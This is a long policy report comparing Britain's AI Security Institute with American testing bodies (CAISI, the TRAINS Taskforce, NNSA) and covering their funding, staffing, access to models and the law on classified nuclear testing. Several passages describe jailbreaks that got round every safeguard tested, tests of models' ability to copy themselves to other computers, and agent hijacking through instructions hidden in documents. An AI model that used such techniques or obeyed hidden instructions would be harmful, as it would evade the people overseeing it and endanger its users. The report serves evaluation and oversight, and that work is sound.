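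Peter Kyle, then Labour's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In 2023 the institute had also planned to test for bias and discrimination, which Kyle did not list.

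The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the change in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It pointed to a new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. It argued that such systems create security risks themselves because attackers can exploit them. The UK institute continued some of its research on AI's effects on society after the change, including one of the largest experiments yet on political persuasion by AI.

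### Pay and recruitment

Hogarth said the hardest problem the taskforce had faced was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

The institute still pays more than an ordinary government technology post. Most offers for a research role there fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to an advert reposted on the site Jobs Radar. That includes a "technical allowance" on top of base salary, which lets a department pay scarce specialists more without raising the salary scale for everyone else. The role is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary. The top figure is far below what a leading AI company can offer an experienced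 researcher.

In 2024 the institute also approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, about its recruitment process, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The people the institute wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and had firm expectations about how an employer should treat them. A technical candidate now typically sends a CV and a short statement, takes a coding test at home and goes through two to four interviews, a process close to an AI company's.

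The AI Security Institute says it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, though non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. Few people have experience of training or testing frontier models, and many of them are not British. In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, so that it could recruit people who lived near the main AI companies and didn't want to move to London.

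Some people joined the taskforce on secondment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, came in 2023 to develop tests of social effects. DSIT also said companies had expressed interest in lending staff. Secondments quickly bring in current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to an AI company in a year may find it awkward to criticise that company's model in a report.

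### Computers and the security agencies

The taskforce first worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to get computing power for its researchers. For larger experiments, it helped launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The full machine opened in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, more than twice as many as Venado at Los Alamos. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power for researchers, and the institute has priority access to it.

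According to its recruitment pages, the institute has priority access to computing worth more than £1.5 billion. This sum covers the Research Resource and the national programme for an exascale supercomputer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second, so part of it was for machines that had not been built. In August 2024 the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing, including the exascale machine in Edinburgh, but it revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025.

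Isambard-AI also does less for the testing of commercial models than its size suggests, because a model that testers reach through the developer's servers runs on the developer's chips. The institute needs its own large computer mainly for models whose weights anyone can download, and for research that involves retraining a model or examining its inner workings. Any test that involved state secrets would need a different computer, because Isambard-AI is a university machine built for research.

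DSIT argued in the institute's founding document that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute turned to agencies that already had that knowledge. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023, as did Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. After the institute was renamed in 2025, it was also to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

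Britain therefore built the AI side of its institute from scratch and relied on existing agencies for classified information. A tester who needed to know whether a model's answer matched something in classified files could ask colleagues in the agencies that held those files. How often this happens, and on what computers, is not public.

### Money and staff by year

The published figures use different measures, so they show the direction of growth better than its exact rate.

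| Period | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One researcher in June; a team with 150 years of combined experience in October | £100 million to start |
| 2024 | 23 technical researchers in February; more than 30 in May | The 2024–25 sum, promised each year to the end of the decade |
| 2025–26 | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| October 2026 | | A further £120 million announced |

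The AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that it wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. In May it had a little over half that number. The later figures for technical staff and annual funding come from the AI Security Institute, whose technical total excludes its policy and operations staff.

At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, more than eight times the $10 million maximum that Congress allowed the American centre at NIST for fiscal year 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in testing capacity, because the British sum also pays for research and the American centre can call on national laboratories with their own budgets. Still, it is hard to see how a centre with $10 million could hire a comparable team.

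The chancellor, John Healey, announced the extra £120 million before his autumn budget, in a package that also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The £120 million is for research, technical standards and testing new systems, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much it adds to the annual budget depends on how many years it has to cover.

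### What the institute could test at each stage

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of the risks of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The demonstrations were meant to persuade visiting ministers that these risks deserved attention, and did not systematically test any one model.

By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. Its first published results, in May, covered models that were already public. It tested their hacking skills, their knowledge of chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and how well they could act on their own. The models could solve simple, school-level hacking exercises but struggled with university-level ones. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes how even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get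 round a model's safety training, worked on the models.

Hogarth reported in the same document that agents built by the institute ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. An agent is a model with tools and a program that lets it work through a task in many steps. The ranking matters because an evaluator with a badly built agent will underestimate the model inside it. That month the institute also published Inspect, its testing software, which other governments and companies later adopted.

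Late in 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The department, where Hogarth had found one researcher about 18 months earlier, now had staff testing some of the world's most capable models.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. The report is valuable because the same team had given similar tasks to successive models for two years, so it could show change over time. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert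 would take, was doubling about every eight months.

In biology and chemistry, models were outperforming researchers with PhDs on knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests covered separate steps under simplified conditions, so they don't show that a model could have escaped from a well-guarded company.

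The institute also found that safeguards were improving, although its testers bypassed those of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden question, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A delay of several hours would stop a casual user but do much less against a skilled group with a few days to spare, particularly once someone had published the method.

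In the persuasion experiment, published in *Science*, researchers from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Further training and different prompts made the models considerably more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

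In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company's safeguards may therefore keep a given level of hacking ability from criminals for only about half a year, after which they could download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards.

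Much of the institute's pre-release work stays private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, citing the department's annual report. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these were or whether developers fixed them all.

The institute also kept its direct access to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in Byrne's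 *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the directors also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham responded with four principles for international talks in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. One is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. He also credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute. Few directorates in a British ministry have had that much influence on a prime minister after three years, though such influence depends on who holds the office.

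### Dependence on the companies

The companies promised access in June 2023, before the institute existed, and the commitment remains voluntary. In May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee praised the institute's staff but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Hogarth had written earlier that month of "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-release testing. Both accounts could be true, since access was voluntary and some companies were cooperating.

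Ministers have repeatedly declined to commit to new powers. In July 2025, when an MP asked whether the institute would get a statutory basis, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in the House of Lords in October. The argument works for a hospital's diagnostic software, which has a regulator, but is weaker for a general-purpose model that could help someone design a weapon, because no existing regulator would see the model before its release.

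The weakness of voluntary access became plain in September 2026. According to reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A developer can complete a launch in less time than that, and the institute had no legal power to shorten the delay.

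Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release or the reporting of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

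A British law would be of limited help because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government told an American company to withhold its model from testing, the company would have to choose which government to obey, and it might delay its British launch. The law would be more useful against a company that was reluctant for commercial reasons.

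Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should instead rely less on pre-release testing and do more to support private British evaluators and to study problems such as how to verify what an AI system is doing. They also worry about stretching its technical staff too thinly. Nobody can interrupt the institute's work on open-weight models, because it can download the weights and run them on Isambard-AI without asking permission. But by the time an open-weight model appears, a closed one with similar abilities has usually been on sale for months.

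### Short tests and departing staff

Even when a company cooperates, testers may have only a short time with a new model. In their joint publications of late 2024, the British and American institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources and might have found more with longer testing. A short test can understate the danger because it leaves less time for repeated attempts and for building a good agent.

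DSIT acknowledged this danger at the start. In its 2023 document, it described an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate a system, and promised research into it. It also warned that tests may not find the limits of a model's abilities. This limitation explains why the institute won't call any model safe, and it means ministers can take little comfort from a report that finds nothing alarming.

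Keeping staff is a related difficulty, since a tester who has worked with several generations of models is hard to replace. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that the institute lost Chowdhury within months of announcing her arrival. AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. The institute has responded by offering work that companies can't, including access to several developers' models and contact with the security agencies, along with the chance to publish. Its growth to more than 100 technical staff suggests that this has worked well enough so far, but doesn't show how long people stay. The Commons committee wants the government to protect the institute's access to talent.

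Moves into industry also raise questions about independence. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, the state agency for ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what safeguards were in place. Her complaint was about ARIA, not the institute, but the institute has to manage similar conflicts among its own staff and advisers because it recruits from the companies it tests and depends on their goodwill.

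Parliament has also had trouble getting the institute's attention. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for confirmation. The date the institute offered fell in a parliamentary recess. In his letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The institute publishes only part of its work, so it needs some outside scrutiny, and a select committee is the obvious place for it.

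### What American law would allow

The United States could copy much of this without a new law. A cabinet secretary can create a testing centre inside an existing department, as the Department of Commerce did in 2023. Agencies can hire outside specialists under ordinary contracts, and the Economy Act lets one agency pay another for services such as supercomputer time. The intelligence agencies can help design tests, and the head of a centre can brief the president.

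An American centre could legally match British salaries. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of the British institute's usual range is about $190,000. The ordinary ceiling for federal salaries is a little under $200,000, and a special authority for critical posts allows about $250,000 with approval from the government's personnel and budget offices. But an American centre recruits in the same country as the highest-paying companies, and it needs enough money in its budget to fill the posts.

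American law is much stricter about nationality. Annual spending acts generally forbid agencies from paying non-citizens for work in the continental United States, with exceptions such as permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. An executive order also reserves most career posts for citizens and nationals. The British institute fills technical posts with people from nearly every country, which NIST can't do, although it can bring in foreign scientists as guest researchers. Fewer people still are eligible for classified work, because security clearances normally require citizenship.

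Borrowing staff from AI companies is also harder. The main American scheme for temporary exchanges, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations, but not companies such as OpenAI. A centre can hire a company's former employee, but criminal law bars that person from official work that would affect their financial interests, so a researcher who still owns shares in a developer would usually have to sell them or avoid working on its models. Another law generally prevents the old employer from supplementing their federal salary.

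Britain's promise of funding until the end of the decade is the hardest of its choices for the United States to copy. A president can propose such funding, but the Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. Congress could appropriate several years' funding at once, but the bills now before it would at most authorise annual sums.

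## The American institute and its interagency task force, 2023 to May 2026

The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit and a few days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Department of Commerce put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which had worked on measurement since 1901 and tested AI software since the 1990s. NIST therefore started with far more testing experience than the British ministry, but it had little access to secret information about nuclear and biological weapons. The institute had to rely on other agencies for that.

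### Why officials chose a standards agency

NIST staff had worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and on bias in facial recognition for many years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Testers in that kind of work keep some of the test data secret, score every system the same way and report how uncertain the scores are, and evaluators of frontier models need to do the same.

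NIST also isn't a regulator, so a company can show it a flaw in an unreleased model without giving evidence to an agency that could fine the company. NIST's departing director, Laurie Locascio, told Bloomberg Government, "We've been working with companies for decades." Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, liked that NIST served every part of government.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations made a similar case to the House Appropriations Committee, calling NIST "trusted and impartial". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called the centre "the right institutional home" for evaluation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Praise from industry shows that companies are willing to work with NIST, but they may favour it partly because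 it can't compel them.

NIST usually publishes its methods so that anyone can repeat a measurement, a tradition that fits this work badly. Testers can't publish questions about making a nerve agent, because the questions might help someone make one and developers could train their models to pass the test.

### The change from safety institute to CAISI

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. A month later Fortune (2025) judged it "effectively done for anyway", after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees. The institute survived, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI.

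Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the center was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House gave the center more work, including national security evaluations and studies of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions.

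Testing continued under the new name. Representative Obernolte said at a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre had kept "many of the same functions", MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the same hearing that the centre should focus on standards. By July he was also telling Congress that the centre needed more resources for "the important work of testing and evaluation", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

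### What the centre had by May 2026

No law established the centre, as America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out. It relied on NIST's general duties, which include providing the means and methods for making measurements that match national standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could therefore reorganise the centre without asking Congress. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and by early May Chris Fall had the job.

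Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its operating budget to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The think tank puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 42 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contracts. The centre's annual appropriation was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

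NIST's budget documents do not give the centre's headcount separately. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, including posts for research on standards and generative AI outside the centre. CyberScoop (2026) reported that NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 more posts and let the centre publish eight evaluation reports that year instead of four. The Institute for Progress estimates that $26 million a year would cover basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, and that the centre would need $84 million to do everything in the Action Plan.

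Computing is a small part of these sums. The institute's method implies about $1.8 million a year for computing in the smaller budget and $5.7 million in the larger one. NIST set aside about $1.8 million of its requested increase for equipment of all kinds. That equipment money would buy five servers with eight H200 chips each, assuming a server costs $350,000. Five servers would finish the ten-attempt test in about 12 days, compared with 58 days for one server.

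The little public evidence about the centre's own computers comes from its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The testers ran the weights locally rather than through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The largest of those models have about 670 billion parameters, which would fit on one such server at one byte per parameter. The centre therefore owned or rented at least that much computing capacity, but the evaluation doesn't show that it had a large cluster.

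NIST has a 578-acre main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and another campus in Boulder, Colorado. Staff at both dealt with black mould, leaks, repeated blackouts and unreliable internet, according to a March 2024 Washington Post investigation that the Daily Caller News Foundation summarised. The administration nevertheless proposed cutting NIST's budget for maintenance and major repairs from $128 million to $88 million in fiscal 2027.

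### What NIST could not supply

The clearest gap was nuclear weapons. In a March 2026 presentation, the centre described its national security evaluations as covering "cyber, chemical, and biological domains" (NIST, 2026), a list that omits nuclear risks. The people who can judge an answer about warhead design work mostly for the Department of Energy, under the rules for Restricted Data.

NIST had 150 posts in biotechnology and biomanufacturing, more than it had for AI, but these staff mostly develop reference materials and measurements for products such as biological medicines. An expert in measuring the purity of a drug may not know whether an amateur could grow a dangerous virus by following a model's instructions. The 34 posts in the 2027 request wouldn't fill this gap either, since the job titles include two senior specialists in offensive hacking but no biologist, chemist or nuclear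 scientist.

NIST also lacked large classified computers like those at the weapons laboratories. It had no power to make developers submit models, and an arrangement with other agencies could not give it that power.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Commerce announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to try to fill the gaps in expertise and facilities. The institute chairs it. Its subjects include hacking, critical infrastructure, conventional military power, and nuclear, chemical and biological security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources.

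NIST has not published a list of who lends what. The table sets out what each founding member could bring.

| Member | Expertise | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| The NIST centre (chair) | Model testing and measurement | Agreements with developers, test software |
| Department of Energy and ten national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, radioactive materials, other sciences | Supercomputers, classified networks, systems for Restricted Data |
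| National Security Agency | Hacking and codes | Classified computing |
| Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office | Military uses of AI | Military users who can judge a result |
| Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Attacks on power, water and other infrastructure | Contacts with the companies that run it |
| National Institutes of Health | Biomedical research | Biologists and laboratories |

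The ten laboratories include at least one that is not a weapons laboratory, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies. In March, NIST still named only the founding members, so it's unclear who joined later and what they added.

### How evaluators from other agencies join a test

The centre usually acts first because it has the agreements with developers. It receives a model, often one with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government may then take part in the test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Taskforce members also write new tests together and carry out joint red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The centre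 then passes the findings to security agencies to use in their own work.

A specialist doesn't always need to use the centre's computers. A weapons scientist could write an unclassified question that stands in for a classified one, have the centre's engineers put it to the model, and read the replies in a secure room at a national laboratory. This works over an ordinary connection to the developer's servers, but the test is less precise because the scientist has to avoid the most revealing questions and may be unable to tell the engineers why one answer is worrying and another isn't.

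The alternative is to test the model where the classified information is held. The centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW went further and reported that the models "will be tested" there. NIST didn't say which computers evaluators would use or whether any classified testing had already taken place under those agreements.

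Agencies can also lend people for months at a time. The Institute for Progress suggests that the lending agencies keep paying these people's salaries, and that other agencies buy evaluation work from the centre. It calls both "piecemeal solutions" that wouldn't be enough even for the smaller centre it describes.

### Borrowing compared with owning

For testing AI models on nuclear risks, borrowing staff and facilities from the Department of Energy is clearly better. NIST would gain little from its own vault and classified network, because the department would still have to supply the people and decide what they could discuss. A weapons physicist who transferred permanently to NIST would also gradually lose touch with the classified work that made them useful. The same argument applies, a little less strongly, to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are expensive to keep safe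 even when no AI model needs checking.

The case for borrowing computers is weaker, because testers need them at short notice and NIST's public description of the taskforce includes no guarantee of a fixed number of machine hours. If the centre controlled a small group of servers, it could start the unclassified part of a test on the day a model arrived.

Borrowing also spreads knowledge unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of users. The White House hurriedly set up another interagency task force, and weeks later CISA still had no access to the model, according to the Institute for Progress. CISA was a founding member of TRAINS, which had existed for 17 months. Membership in TRAINS evidently didn't guarantee that an agency would get a model when it needed one, though this doesn't prove that TRAINS had failed at its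 own job, which was to test models and not to handle emergencies.

If a borrowed specialist reaches a conclusion from classified information, the specialist's own agency decides who may read that conclusion. The centre might receive a warning without the reasoning behind it, and would then have trouble telling the developer what to fix.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total is hard to interpret because NIST didn't define an evaluation, so one could be a short check of a single skill or weeks of work by several agencies. NIST also didn't say how many models the count covered, how many evaluations involved TRAINS members or how often a developer changed something as a result.

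Most of this work is private. In January 2025, soon after its joint tests with the British, the institute described experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email and an AI agent follows them. Its engineers built an imitation of Google's office software for these experiments and filled it with thousands of realistic files. The model assessments the institute published after becoming CAISI were of Chinese systems, with American models included for comparison.

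That choice is practical because many Chinese models are open-weight, so the centre needs no agreement with the developer and has no confidential information to protect. The Action Plan also called for published evaluations of them. In its first report on DeepSeek, the centre found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its study of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was partly about censorship. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% when it was asked in English, NIST reported.

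The most informative of these reports covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions in two of them, including PortBench, a software test the centre built itself. NIST concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The British institute's later figure for hacking was four to seven months, which is close enough to suggest that neither badly misjudged the gap.

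Such reports help an American company decide whether to use a Chinese model, but they give much less information about the dangers of unreleased American models, which the agreements with developers were meant to uncover. The American centre could publish combined results from its 40 or more evaluations, as the British institute did in its trends report, without exposing any one company's secrets.

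## Nuclear testing in classified environments since 2024

NIST's centre has no weapons physicists, so testing AI models for nuclear risk fell to NNSA, whose laboratories design the country's warheads. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024, seven months before Commerce announced the TRAINS Taskforce. This testing is the best-documented case of classified nuclear testing of a frontier model, but the results remain secret, and nearly all the published detail concerns a safety tool that came out of the work.

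### Why even the marks can be secret

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, this covers a lot of ordinary physics, so the regulations also include presumptions for officials to start from. Officials should presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making weapons material are secret, and that basic science, the general effects of nuclear explosions and civilian reactors are not, except for enrichment technology.

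Testers can therefore question a model about reactor physics in an ordinary office. They won't learn much about its knowledge of weapons that way, since a good physics student could answer most of the questions. Once they move on to weapon design, every part of the test may be secret. A precise question about a component reveals what its author thinks is important, and the reference answer is secret too. The model's reply may also be secret, even if the model has read only public text. Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value, and selecting and arranging public facts is much of what a language model does.

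The marks given to a model's answers can also reveal sensitive information, though this is less obvious. Books and websites contain both right and wrong claims about how bombs work. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of such a claim if they suspect that it is classified, because that would tell readers which source to trust. A weapons physicist who marks a model's answer as correct does much the same thing. Even if the answers came entirely from public sources, a full set of marks could show which published claims about bombs are true.

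A developer can't avoid this by doing its own testing. Its staff can collect the model's answers, but they don't know which ones are right, and the people who do know aren't allowed to tell them.

A nuclear test also needs people who can decide what is classified. Under the regulations, a trained classifier may rule only on subjects in which they have expertise, and only by following existing guidance. If no guidance covers a model's answer, it goes to the Department of Energy's director of classification, who has up to 90 days to decide. Until then, staff must protect it at least as Secret Restricted Data. Novel answers are the most likely to be delayed this way, and they are also the ones testers would most want to discuss with the developer.

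The law is less clear about what happens on a company's own premises. The Atomic Energy Act seems to make weapons information secret from the moment it is created, but under the regulations only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party has generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must notify the public. A court has tested the department's power to stop private publication only once. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled the question. An engineer who got a weapon design out of a chatbot at work might be in a similar position to the article's author. NNSA avoids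 this uncertainty when it runs the test itself, because the government then controls the results from the start.

### Claude in a Top Secret environment

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* gave the first public account of NNSA's work with Claude in November 2024. NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot then expanded to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, and was due to run through February 2025.

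Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. That is plausible, because Microsoft's GPT-4 service for the intelligence agencies went live only in May 2024 and still had to pass the agencies' testing and accreditation.

Claude probably ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud during the pilot, though neither NNSA nor Anthropic has named the system. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon, and AWS says the cloud also serves federal civilian agencies and research centres. NNSA and Anthropic didn't need to build a data centre for the pilot.

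It is unclear how secret NNSA's questions could be, because no cloud was yet approved to process Restricted Data across the organisation. The testers may have had permission for this one project, or they may have worded their questions to avoid the most sensitive material.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public therefore doesn't know whether Claude ever produced anything that worried a weapons scientist. Both models were already on sale, so the pilot came too late to delay their release if they had proved dangerous, though it could still have led to better safeguards.

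### The presidential instructions of 2024 and 2026

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that turned this kind of pilot into a standing duty. The memorandum gave NIST's institute hacking, biology and chemistry to test and left nuclear and radiological risks to NNSA, which explains the gap in the institute's own list of subjects. It set out in some detail what NNSA should try to develop within 120 days (White House (2024)):

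- computers for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data
- automated evaluations, with regular updates
- an interface through which human experts could question a model
- legal and technical arrangements for moving models in quickly, whether they came from companies, from the government or from public downloads

This is close to a specification for a nuclear testbed, and it is more exact than anything in the bills before Congress. The memorandum also gave NNSA 180 days to show that it could complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. NNSA was to test the model as received and, where appropriate, a version trained further to improve its performance. The 30 days would start only once NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so any months spent getting it into a classified system wouldn't count.

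The Department of Energy also had to send the president a yearly assessment summarising each evaluation, recommending any corrective action and judging whether the test methods were good enough. In the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then NNSA administrator, said the government had "a responsibility to evaluate" AI's potential impacts.

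President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly aims to speed up the use of AI in military and intelligence work, and its public text doesn't require NNSA to test models for nuclear risk. It does call for a plan, within 90 days, that should include an AI "test range" for national security, if Congress provides the money. It also provides for a classified annex, which could cover nuclear testing.

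NNSA may not need a presidential memorandum to continue testing. An undated overview, the Department of Energy's *AI*, describes NNSA as leading nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole US government. But the 2024 memorandum no longer supports the 30-day target and the yearly assessment, and an agency with other urgent work may neglect them.

### The list of warning signs and the classifier

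After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic turned to safeguards. They wanted a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

Much of what NNSA knew about recognizing worrying conversations was secret, while Anthropic had real conversations to learn from but had to protect its users' privacy. NNSA therefore used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

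This is a practical way to tell a developer what to fix when its engineers can't read the findings. The engineers could learn which conversations to catch without being told why each one was dangerous. A list that is safe to share has to leave out signs that would themselves reveal a secret, so the classifier may miss a conversation that only someone with classified knowledge would recognise as dangerous.

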